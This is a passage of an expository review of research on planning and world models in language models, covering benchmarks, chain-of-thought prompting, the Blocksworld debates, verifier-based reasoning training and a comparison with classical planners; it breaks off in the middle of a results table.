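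The researchers then randomly replaced some of a model's turns with different legal ones, after which it had to continue to the destination. With a 1% chance of replacement at each step, the success rate of a model trained on shortest routes fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. The street map they reconstructed from the model's directions contained streets that do not exist, some of them passing over others.

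More systematic tests pointed to the lack of a consistent map as the cause. The same continuations should be possible from an intersection whichever route leads there, but the models often treated an intersection reached by two routes as two different places, even though they tracked state fairly well.

A model trained on random walks through the city handled detours much better than one trained on shortest routes, which contain no wrong turns and therefore no examples of recovering from them. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a network trained on random games had a more consistent world model than one trained on championship games. Wang and colleagues found similar gaps in the reachability tables of networks trained on a fixed map. In each case, training to predict the next token produced a better or worse world model depending on which situations the data covered.

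A model can also predict accurately without having learned a general rule. In a later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of simulated planets. It predicted the planets' future positions well, but when the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity.

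### Checking a move and surveying the possibilities

General-purpose language models learn from text about everything, so researchers usually test their grasp of actions by asking questions. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used ACPBench-Hard, a set of 1,040 questions about 13 planning domains. Some of its eight question types cover single actions, such as which ones are possible now or what one of them would change. Others cover everything that could happen from a given state. Reachability questions, for example, are about which facts some sequence of actions could bring about, and landmark questions are about facts that must hold at some point in every plan. In the Sussman anomaly, "A is clear" is a landmark because no plan can move A onto B without first uncovering A.

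To find out whether these questions measure one ability or several, Huang, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. The best balance of fit and simplicity came from a model with two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, in which the probability of a correct answer is

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

where b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each ability and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Since the two factors multiply, being very good at one thing cannot make up for being bad at the other. A version in which the abilities could compensate for each other fitted little better than a single ability.

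The researchers distinguish operational reasoning, which covers checking actions and working out their immediate results, from structural enumeration, which covers reachability and landmarks. Operational reasoning improved with larger models and with written reasoning, but structural enumeration barely improved with either. Giving the models files to keep track of visited states and dead ends didn't help much. The models did especially badly on questions about which actions could ever become possible, getting only 2.9% of free-form answers right. With written reasoning, they got 63% right on the yes-or-no version, where guessing would score 50%.

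Probes of the Qwen3.5 models suggest that part of the difficulty is in using information the network has already computed. When judging whether a proposed answer was valid, a model was right 50% of the time, which is chance, while a probe of its activations was right 66% of the time. The gap was widest on questions about what an action would change, where the probe reached 88%. The probe reached only about 58% on landmarks and on which actions could become possible, so the activations held much less information there that a probe could read.

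Huang, Zhang and colleagues also tried to locate the failure in Qwen3.5-27B. In one condition the model wrote a program to list the possible states, and in another they gave it a complete and correct list.

| Question type | Written reasoning alone | Model writes a program to list the states | Researchers supply the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable facts | 56.9% | 35.4% | 70.0% |
| Landmarks | 53.8% | 22.3% | 52.3% |
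| Actions that could become possible | 6.9% | 7.7% | 10.0% |
| Result of an action | 76.2% | 13.1% | 74.6% |

A correct list clearly improved answers about reachable facts, a false one made them much worse, and irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. But the correct list didn't help with landmarks, so the lack of a list can't be the whole problem. The programs failed mostly because the model had described the planning problem incorrectly in the code. Whenever a program listed the states correctly, the model gave the right answer.

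The largest of these models had 27 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026. Huang, Zhang and colleagues left out proprietary systems, partly because of cost. The leading models now solve many complete planning problems, so they may no longer have the weakness in structural enumeration, or they may be able to plan despite it.

### Inferring the rules of a hidden machine

Questions like these come with the rules written out. In *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could discover the rules itself. The model had to identify a hidden deterministic finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string of letters and moves between a fixed number of states. The machine accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in. The model could submit a string to find out whether the machine accepted it, or propose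 a complete description of the machine. If the description was wrong, the model received a string for which the description gave the wrong result.

In one easy case, the machine accepted every string containing at least one b. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, identified it on the third proposal. Its first proposal accepted nothing, and the counterexample was "bba". Its second accepted everything, and the counterexample was "aaa". The classic algorithms for this task needed six and nine steps on the same machine.

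The comparison reversed on harder machines. The test used 80 machines with up to nine states each and allowed each model up to twice as many queries as the better of two classic algorithms needed. With four or five states, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 85% of the time, while the three models that ran without written reasoning never succeeded. With eight or nine states, no model succeeded more than 25% of the time, while the classic algorithms solved every case. When Gemini did succeed at that size, it used about 46% more queries than one of those algorithms.

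Menaged and colleagues sorted the failures by checking whether a standard program could infer the machine from the answers a model had collected. If it could, the model had failed to draw the right conclusion; otherwise, it had asked the wrong questions. Every model failed in both ways, though the stronger ones were better at choosing questions. The models also became less consistent as they collected more evidence. After about 60 steps, even the most consistent model wasted about a fifth of its queries on questions whose answers it could already have worked out.

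The design made the task harder because the models kept a list of their queries and the replies but lost their earlier reasoning, so they had to reconstruct their theory of the machine at every step. The researchers left out the reasoning version of GPT-5.4 because of its cost, although a small trial suggested it would do about as well as the other reasoning models.

An agent that uses business software may not have to infer the rules at all. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* considers systems whose rules differ between customers and change over time. In these systems, an agent that looks up the current rules while working predicts the effects of its actions more reliably than one that learned the rules in advance. A model of the world can therefore be partly in the network and partly in documents the agent reads.

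### Language models as simulators

Developers have also begun to train language models to predict what an environment will do. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes two models that imitate seven kinds of environment, including web pages, Android phones and the command line. Each model takes the history of an interaction and the agent's next action, and writes what the agent would see. In one example, an agent starts a Python program that runs out of memory, and the model predicts the full error message.

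The team trained these models on more than 10 million records of real interactions, then used reinforcement learning to make their predictions more accurate. The models did significantly better than existing frontier models on the team's own benchmark, which compares predictions with what the real environments returned. The team also used the models to train other agents. Those that practised in the simulated environments improved more than those that practised only in real ones, partly because the team could make the simulator produce rare problems, such as a full disk in the middle of an installation.

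This is a counterexample to the idea that predicting text can't yield a transition rule, at least when the environment consists of text. It is weaker evidence about ordinary language models, since the Qwen Team considered special training worthwhile. *Qwen-AgentWorld* also produces its predictions through long written reasoning, so the transition rule does not operate in a single forward pass. *Report on LLMs and model-based planning* suggests that this may limit what the model can predict, because it can reason in writing only about states that fit into a compact description. Such a description can easily capture the arrangement of ten blocks, but it may not be able to capture the contents of a messy kitchen.

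Some simulators keep the state outside the network. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), a language model acts as the environment, using tools that include a stored record of the current state and a set of rules reconstructed from real logs. When the real environment would reveal information the model has no access to, the model is instructed to "produce plausible content" and note the uncertainty. Plausible content is reasonable for training an agent, but an agent deciding whether to delete a file needs the file's actual contents.

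Interaction logs also don't always show which events cause which. In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Song and Cai (2026) give the example of a log in which payment always comes before shipment. The payment may authorise the shipment, or some hidden event may trigger both. Both explanations fit the log, but they predict different results if an agent makes a payment without the hidden event. Song and Cai prove that a model fitted only to observed sequences can keep making wrong predictions of this kind no matter how much data it has.

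### Must a general agent contain a world model?

Richens and colleagues proved that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, regardless of its architecture or training.

Their theorem makes several assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The probability P that action a leads from state s to state s′ never changes. The agent sees the whole state and always takes the same action given the same history and goal. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between several sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so δ = 0 describes a perfect agent.

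The proof shows how to recover P from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a block 70% of the time. To find this out, you give the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can press the left button and then succeed in at most 60 of its next 100 attempts, or press the right button and then succeed in more than 60. A competent robot presses the right button, because more than 60 successes is much more likely. If you raise the threshold to 80, it presses the left one. It switches at a threshold close to 70, so you can estimate the probability by finding that threshold.

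The error of this estimate, written P̂, is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

One hundred attempts correspond to n = 201, because the button press counts as one subgoal and each attempt and its outcome count as two more. A perfect robot's choices then determine the 70% to within about 5 percentage points, and the choices of a robot with δ = 0.5 determine it to within about 6.5. In Blocksworld every legal move has only one possible outcome, so P is always 0 or 1 and the bound is zero. An agent that met the condition there would have to encode the rules exactly.

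Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception, because Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can be optimal even though these probabilities cannot be recovered from its choices. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they tested agents that did not meet the theorem's condition because they failed completely on some goals. The method still recovered the environment with a low average error, which fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

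Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires good performance only on average, rather than on every goal. Both versions still need an agent that is already good at a wide range of goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if the agent isn't, a false model of the environment could explain its behaviour equally well.

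Whether language models meet that condition is disputed. The taxi models that got lost after a forced turn did not meet it, and neither did the models that failed on hidden automata. The theorem is still a useful reply to the claim that a system might become a fully general planner through habits alone, without knowing what actions do. If language models become that general, they will have acquired a world model, whether or not they learned it from text alone.

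But Richens and colleagues say they prove only that a world model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table listing the best action for every history and goal would also satisfy the theorem. You could work out the gripper's 70% from the table's entries, even though the system just looks up actions and never predicts anything.

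## Chain-of-thought prompting

A language model can read what it has already written, so it does not have to track a changing situation in its activations alone. In 2022, researchers found two simple ways to make models write intermediate steps without further training.

### Worked examples and a single phrase

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a few solved problems before each new question. This was already common practice, but the solved problems usually contained only a question and an answer, and Wei and colleagues added the reasoning in between. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The worked answer is that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and 5 + 6 = 11. The new question was about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example left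 out the reasoning. When the example included it, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

Eight such examples raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 18% to 57% on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. On single-step problems, the examples made little difference or lowered scores. They also helped only the largest models of the time, with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than they did without the examples.

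The benefit came from reasoning steps written before the answer, since two variants without them did little better than ordinary examples. In one, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, to test whether extra text helped only by giving the model more forward passes before it had to answer. In the other, the model gave its reasoning after the answer, to test whether the examples helped only by reminding it of relevant knowledge.

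Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, used no worked examples. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, then ran the model again on its own output with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" added. This raised the score of an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. The same model scored 48.7% with eight worked examples. On questions about where three objects end up after a series of swaps, the added sentence raised the score from 31.3%, about what guessing would give, to 52.4%. It did not help on commonsense questions.

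### Writing down the state

Questions about swapped objects are close to what a planner has to do, because the answer depends on a state that changes with every step. A model could solve the Sussman anomaly in writing like this:

```
State: C on A. A and B on the table. Clear: B, C.
Move C to the table.
State: A, B and C on the table. Clear: A, B, C.
Move B onto C.
State: B on C. A and C on the table. Clear: A, B.
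Move A onto B.
State: A on B, B on C. C on the table. Clear: A. Goal reached.
```

To write each state, the model only has to work out how one move changes the previous state. If it wrote only the three moves, it would have to reconstruct the arrangement from the beginning each time, as Othello-GPT does from its list of moves.

The written states show two parts of planning, predicting what each move does and checking the result against the goal, but they don't show any comparison of alternatives. The text doesn't explain why C moves first, and the model could have got that from a textbook, a fixed rule or some computation in its activations. If the trace (the tokens a model writes between the question and its final answer) included the comparison, it would also show the model trying B onto C, finding that A is now under two blocks, and going back.

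Wei and colleagues included a loose kind of planning task, in which a model turns a request into robot commands. In one example, the user asks for something that isn't a fruit. The written reasoning leads to an energy bar, and the plan is to find it, pick it up, find the user and put it down. The reasoning determines which object to fetch, but the four commands are what you would expect for fetching anything. Wei and colleagues left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'".

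### What written steps add in theory

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the input tokens in parallel. A longer input therefore adds parallel computation but no sequential steps. Some problems seem to need more sequential steps as the input grows, such as working out the final state of a machine that reads a string of letters.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how far written steps remove this limit. The table gives their results for an input of n tokens, along with earlier results for transformers that answer without writing steps. Some of the limits depend on standard conjectures about which problems are harder than others.

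| Number of written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems within reach of very shallow circuits, which leaves out some finite automata |
| About log n | Slightly more, but still not whether one node in a directed graph leads to another |
| About n | Every finite automaton, and possibly more |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

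The proof for finite automata uses the steps much as the block example does. The transformer writes the machine's current state as a token. On the next forward pass, it reads that token, uses attention to find the next input letter, and looks up the resulting state. Blocksworld with a fixed set of blocks is itself a finite automaton. Its states are the arrangements of the blocks, and its input letters are the moves. A transformer that writes down each arrangement could therefore, in principle, check a plan of any length.

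For the last row, Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records only what changed in one step: the machine's new internal state, the symbols it wrote and the direction it moved. To work out what is on some part of the tape, the transformer uses attention to find the most recent token that records a change there. STRIPS likewise records only what each action changes.

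In the other direction, an ordinary computer can imitate the transformer without much trouble, because each forward pass only has to compare the current token with all the earlier ones. Together the two proofs give

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

where CoT(t) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing t steps, TIME(t) is the set that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and the right-hand side ignores logarithmic factors. If t is a polynomial in n, so is t² + n², and all three cover the same problems.

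This fits the experiment with the dots, because identical dots give the network more forward passes but cannot record which state the machine has reached. The construction assumes an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard architecture, so it describes models that are similar, but not identical, to the ones people use.

### Can a feedforward network plan?

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, argued in 2024 that language models will never be able to plan, no matter how large they are or how much they are trained. In his view, planning means simulating the future, which language models can't do because their architectures are "static and feedforward, incapable of recurrence or iteration".

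In one of Newport's examples, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, had to change one number on the left side of 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 so that the total became 106. It gave a wrong answer. According to Newport, people see which number to change by simulating what would happen to the sum.

The description is correct for a single forward pass. But as one of Newport's readers pointed out in a comment, a model writes an answer by running the network repeatedly, adding each new token to the input. This is a form of iteration. The equation needs only a few written steps: the total has to rise by 14, 14 is two sevens, so the 4 becomes a 6. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem shows that a transformer can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm by writing out the steps. Many search algorithms run in polynomial time on the problems they suit, so the architecture does not rule out planning.

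Newport could reply that the loop is outside the network, in the program that adds each token to the text. But that program does the same thing whether the model is working on sums, blocks or a poem, so everything specific to the problem comes from the network or the text.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. A model that must give its first move immediately can look ahead only as far as its layers allow. Experiments on Leela's chess network suggest that this may be several moves, but the limit does not increase when the problem gets harder.

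### Why the difficulty of planning doesn't settle the matter

Another theoretical argument concerns the difficulty of planning itself. Deciding whether a problem written in the basic STRIPS form has a plan is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Nearly all computer scientists believe that such problems take more than polynomial time. If so, no transformer that writes a polynomial number of steps can solve every planning problem.

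No classical planner that runs in polynomial time can do so either. The obstacle is the problems themselves, whatever kind of system tries to solve them. Some require plans that are too long. In the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of discs from one peg to another, n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 discs take more than a million. Classical planners take exponential time on the worst cases or stop without solving them, but they are fast on many of the problems people want to solve.

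A search program has one practical advantage on very long problems, because it can erase intermediate results and reuse the memory, while a plain chain-of-thought trace only gets longer. This hardly matters in Blocksworld if any valid plan will do, since putting every block on the table first always gives a fairly short plan.

Merrill and Sabharwal point out a more important limitation of the theorem, which is that it shows suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Ordinary training did not find such weights for the star-graph puzzles. Prompting does not change the weights, so a worked example can help only if the model has already learned, from ordinary text, how to pick up a procedure from a few demonstrations and apply it to a new case.

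### "Chain of Thoughtlessness?"

Whether the models of 2023 and early 2024 could do that with planning procedures was the question for Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*. They wrote five prompts for Blocksworld, each narrower than the one before:

- **Any problem:** the sentence "Let's think step by step".
- **Any problem in PDDL:** solved examples that give the state before and after each action and explain why the action is possible.
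- **Any Blocksworld problem:** solved examples that put every block on the table and then build the goal stacks from the bottom up.
- **Stacking problems:** solved examples in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack.
- **Alphabetical stacking problems:** the same, but the letters in the goal stack always run in alphabetical order.

The stacking examples had two or three blocks, and the test problems had 3 to 20. Stacking problems are easy because you only have to find the bottom block and add the others in the order given by the goal. The researchers tested four of the five prompts on 261 stacking problems, along with a prompt whose solved examples contained no reasoning. A program checked every plan.

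| What the model received with the problem | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Blocksworld examples, plans only | 6.1% | 13.7% | 16.4% |
| Examples with every state written out | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Examples of the general Blocksworld method | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Stacking examples, plans only | 8.8% | 18.0% | 15.7% |
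| Examples of the stacking method | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

Stechly and colleagues emphasise that GPT-4 rose from 3.8% to 59.3% with the stacking examples. They write that only this narrow prompt brings an improvement close to that size, and conclude that models match patterns instead of learning general procedures from examples.

The table doesn't quite support this. The general Blocksworld method took GPT-4 to 51.3%, which is about 86% of the improvement. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did clearly better with the general method than with the narrow one. The examples of the general method begin with blocks in stacks, so the models had to skip the first half of the method, taking the stacks apart, because it was unnecessary here. That is modest generalisation, but it goes beyond copying the nearest example.

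Other results support the researchers' view. When they tested each prompt on the full range of problems it was meant for, only the narrowest prompts helped much. With every prompt, accuracy fell steeply as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples, although the procedure for solving the problem stays the same. Taking the most common of five answers did not help either, because a model usually produced five different plans.

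They found the same decline outside Blocksworld. Wei and colleagues had reported that worked examples let models handle longer problems than those in the examples, but had tested only slightly longer ones. When GPT-4 Turbo had to join the last letters of a long list of words, its accuracy fell to what it was without worked examples. The exception was a task about a coin that some people flip and others don't, where accuracy fell below 90% only at 31 people, perhaps because the model only needs to count the flips.

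Accuracy can decline with length even when a model has learned the procedure. A model that places each block correctly 95% of the time would complete a stack of 20 only about 36% of the time, even if it followed the right method throughout. Stechly and colleagues respond with an arithmetic experiment, in which the models got all 118 possible single-digit calculations right but GPT-4 Turbo still failed on long expressions built from them. From this they conclude that accumulated errors cannot be the cause. But simplifying a long expression also involves finding the next calculation and copying the rest correctly, and a test of isolated calculations does not measure mistakes in either of those steps.

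The most revealing row may be the one where the examples have every state written out, as in the record shown above for the Sussman anomaly. These examples made almost no difference to GPT-4 and seemed to harm Claude 3 Opus. They show the result of each action but not how to choose the next one. The large improvements came only when the examples also included a method for choosing actions, which a person had supplied.

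### Retrieval and the human prompter

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who later worked on the Blocksworld prompts, argued in a 2023 column for *Communications of the ACM* that any planning in such cases came from people. He repeats the argument in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024).

On this account, language models do approximate retrieval. They reconstruct likely text word by word and mix pieces from different sources, whereas a database returns exactly what was stored in it. Language models can therefore produce something new but cannot guarantee an accurate copy of something old. This can look like planning if the training text contained similar problems. As evidence, Kambhampati cites GPT-4's score of about 30% on Blocksworld, which collapsed when his group replaced the names of the objects and actions.

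Kambhampati also distinguishes knowing about plans from making them. A model can list what a wedding needs, and the list is useful as long as nobody tries to carry it out directly. An executable plan also has to account for steps that interfere with each other, as in the Sussman anomaly.

When a prompt improves a score, Kambhampati asks whether the prompt added knowledge about the problem or only told the model to try again, and who decided that the final answer was correct. A person who knows the solution and keeps prompting until the model reaches it may be steering the model without meaning to, as Clever Hans's trainer steered the horse. In that case, the person should get the credit for the answer.

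The 2023 column applied this comparison directly to chain-of-thought prompting, but it does not fit the method used by Wei and colleagues, who wrote their examples in advance. Nobody reacted to the model's attempts. The 2024 version instead applies the comparison to repeated prompting by a person and no longer mentions chain of thought there.

The prompt "Let's think step by step" adds no knowledge about the problem, so it is a good test of Kambhampati's argument that the gains come from knowledge the prompter supplies. It roughly quadrupled a model's score on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and that gain is hard to credit to the person who typed the prompt. On the stacking problems it added at most two percentage points. For these models, Kambhampati's argument fits planning much better than arithmetic.

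One weakness of the argument is that almost any success can be called "retrieval". Kambhampati allows that further training on planning problems might raise a model's scores, but says this would only turn planning into retrieval from memory. That may be true, but then a good score alone can never count against the claim, and the tests that matter are those that use unfamiliar problems or changed names.

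People supply the method in classical planning too. A programmer wrote the search procedure in every classical planner, and nobody concludes that the programmer does the planning. But that procedure works for any problem in PDDL, whereas the Blocksworld method works only for blocks and removes the need to compare alternatives. A model that follows the Blocksworld method correctly on a new arrangement is doing more than retrieving an answer, but it isn't planning. A better test would use a prompt that shows how to search but not how to solve that particular kind of problem.

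### Examples that contain a search

Sel, Jia and Jin (2025) tried to write such prompts in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*. They argue that ordinary worked examples suit planning badly because the examples go straight from problem to solution, so a model that imitates them never learns to abandon a bad start. Their own examples, which build on an earlier method called Algorithm of Thoughts, also include failed attempts and a return to an earlier point. The model does the whole search in a single response, with no other program checking it.

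They changed the earlier method by restating the current state every few steps and by replacing the wrong turns a person had thought of with random ones, taken from four failed attempts and joined to one successful attempt. The table gives GPT-4's scores on Blocksworld and on Logistics, a standard planning domain about delivering packages by truck and plane.

| Examples in the prompt | Blocksworld | Logistics |
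|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 35% | 14% |
| Search | 45% | 24% |
| Search with random wrong turns | 44% | 24% |
| Search with the state restated | 84% | 80% |
| Search with both changes | 82% | 80% |

People score about 78% on the same Blocksworld test. With both changes, the largest Llama 3.1 model's score rose from 25% to 77% on Blocksworld and from 5% to 75% on Logistics. The smallest model's score rose only from 4% to 5% on Blocksworld.

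Nearly all of the improvement came from restating the state. To see why, Sel and colleagues compared the states that a Llama model assumed in Logistics with those its actions would have produced. The two differed far less often when the examples restated the state. Stechly and colleagues found that fully written states did not help, but their examples with written states contained no method for choosing actions, while those of Sel and colleagues did. The different results may mean that a model needs both a way to choose actions and a reliable record of the current state.

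These prompts avoid the part of Kambhampati's objection about steering, since no person or checker reacts to the model's attempts, but the part about added knowledge still applies. In the Blocksworld prompt that Sel and colleagues print, five of the six examples put every block on the table and then rebuild the stacks, which is the same general method that Stechly and colleagues used. The failed attempts in the prompt are brief, such as trying to put D on C, finding that C is not clear, and going back one step. The Logistics examples deliver the packages one at a time, by truck to the airport, by plane to the next city and by truck to the door. This works without comparing different delivery orders because delivering one package doesn't interfere with delivering another.

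In both domains, a model could score well by following the demonstrated recipe and tracking the state accurately. The benchmark accepts any valid plan, even one with unnecessary moves. GPT-4's score of 82% is good evidence that it could follow the consequences of its actions over many steps, which critics had doubted, but much weaker evidence that it compared alternatives.

The Game of 24, another puzzle in the same work, provides better evidence for search. The player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. No simple recipe solves every case, so the player has to try combinations and abandon those that fail. With ordinary worked examples, the model solved 9% of the puzzles, even with a vote over ten attempts. It solved 71% with examples of search and 70% with examples that contained random wrong turns. Seeing a search therefore helped the model, but hints about which combinations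 looked promising made little difference. A person still had to know the type of puzzle in advance and prepare solved examples, which is no longer necessary with models trained to write long traces.

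## Reasoning models that search in writing

A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write a long trace before it answers. OpenAI's o1 started the trend in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025. This training makes the model likely to try an idea, check it and backtrack, even without examples of search in the prompt.

### Rewarding correct answers

*Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) explains the training using R1 as an example. The developer collects many problems whose answers a program can check. For each problem, the model writes traces that each end in an answer, and the program marks the answers right or wrong. The developer then adjusts the network to make the successful traces more probable and the failed ones less probable, and repeats the cycle with the updated model.

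The program checks only the answer. Suppose a model writes eight traces for the Sussman anomaly and two of them end in a correct plan. If one of those two contains a pointless detour, training makes the detour more likely along with the useful steps. Over many problems, steps that tend to lead to right answers, such as writing down the state, should become more common. But training doesn't require the individual steps to be correct or even readable. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early version of R1, by reinforcement learning alone, and its traces mixed English and Chinese. For R1, the company added data and filtering to reduce this mixing.

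Unlike teacher forcing, this kind of training makes the model continue from its own mistakes, so a trace that starts badly earns a reward only if later steps correct it. If the model never solves a problem, the developer has no successful trace to reinforce, so the method works only on models that already succeed some of the time.

### A search written as text

A search has branches and a text does not, but a text can record the branches one after another. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a small example from Countdown, the number puzzle, in which the player has to make 10 from 2, 3 and 5 and use each number once. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* prints the search in a more formal notation, but it runs like this:

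```
Target: 10. Numbers: 2, 3, 5.
Try 2 × 5 = 10. Left: 3, 10.
    3 + 10 = 13. Not 10.
    10 − 3 = 7. Not 10.
Go back to 2, 3, 5.
Try 2 × 3 = 6. Left: 5, 6.
    5 + 6 = 11. Not 10.
    6 − 5 = 1. Not 10.
Go back to 2, 3, 5.
Try 2 + 3 = 5. Left: 5, 5.
    5 + 5 = 10. Goal reached.
```

The first attempt makes 10 immediately but leaves the 3 unused, so it fails one step later. The trace includes predictions of what each operation leaves, alternative attempts, and checks of each result against the goal. If a model writes such a trace for a new problem, and its answer depends on the trace, the model is planning in the sense used here.

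Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, tested whether a network could learn to search in writing. They ran simple search programs on 500,000 Countdown problems and trained a small transformer on the complete records, including the wrong turns. They trained a second transformer on only the best solution to each of the same problems. The search programs had solved only about 57% of the problems, so the first transformer's training data contained 285,000 correct solutions, compared with 500,000 for the second. On problems with new numbers, the first transformer solved 51% and the second 26%.

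On average, the search programs did slightly better than the network that imitated them. But the programs used ordinary code to compute what remained after each operation, while the network had to predict this itself, including the arithmetic. It made about two arithmetic errors per trace. Its searches did not closely follow any one of the twelve strategies in its training data.

Gandhi and colleagues trained the network further by rewarding correct answers. It then solved 36% of a set of previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the search programs had solved. The network can't have got these solutions by copying those programs, though the programs were deliberately crude and a thorough search would have found the answers.

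Writing out more of the search is not always better. In tests on Countdown, *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) found no search strategy that gave both short traces and reliably correct ones. A model trained on shortened traces learned to do part of the search without writing it out, and lost no accuracy. Trace length is therefore a poor measure of how much a model searches.

Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, applied the idea to Blocksworld. They let a small model explore, had a checker mark the branches that failed, and trained the model to name the point it should return to. An ordinary program then cut the text back to that point. The choice of point matters because going back one step doesn't help if the mistake came five steps earlier, and going back to the start discards good work. On problems with 3 to 12 blocks, the model's success rate was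 13 percentage points higher than that of a model trained only on correct solutions.

### Does the verifier deserve the credit?

Kambhampati and colleagues describe this kind of training as "compiling the signal from the verifier into the model parameters". On their account, a language model by itself only proposes plausible answers. One remedy is to add a verifier that rejects bad answers while the system is in use. Reinforcement learning instead uses the verifier during training, so that the model learns to propose fewer answers that the verifier would reject.

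This moves the outsourcing charge from the model's use to its training. But a verifier contributes much less than the person who wrote the Blocksworld prompts. It gives one verdict on a trace that may be thousands of tokens long, and it never supplies a method or a next move. Those have to come from the traces the model happens to write. After training, the model must work on new problems without the verifier. If learning from such verdicts disqualified the model from planning, it would also disqualify a chess player who had learned by losing games. Kambhampati and colleagues themselves mention a saying attributed to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that intelligence is shifting the testing into the generating.

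The objection that the models are only imitating is harder to dismiss, because animals also acquire habits through reward. A model trained on thousands of Blocksworld problems might learn only a recipe for Blocksworld, or it might learn a more general routine of writing down the state, trying an action and checking the result. It would be hard to tell which it had learned from its performance on familiar problems.

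Training a model against a sound verifier, which never passes a bad plan, cannot make the model equally reliable. The model still makes mistakes, so anyone who needs certainty has to run the verifier on the finished plan.

### Reasoning models against classical planners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp compared reasoning models with search programs built for planning. They added Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, so the models are unlikely to have seen the solutions. The tasks were much larger than those in earlier tests of language models. PlanBench, the usual benchmark, has Blocksworld problems with at most 5 blocks, which can be solved in 16 steps or fewer. The largest Blocksworld problems in the new set had 477 blocks and needed plans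 of more than 1,000 steps.

Each model received the domain and the task in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. VAL, a standard program that simulates a plan step by step, checked every answer. The three classical planners, LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task. LAMA is a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu won the agile and satisficing divisions of the 2023 competition, respectively.

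Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, more than any of the planners. Of the planners, Scorpion Maidu solved 234, DecStar 227 and LAMA 204. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205 and DeepSeek-R1 157. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, solved none. The effect of reasoning training is clearest in two OpenAI models released four months apart in 2025. GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks, and GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to reason, solved about ten times as many.

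The table compares the best planner with two of the models. Each number is out of 45, and "hidden" means that random strings replaced all the names.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, names hidden | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches for children, some with allergies) | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
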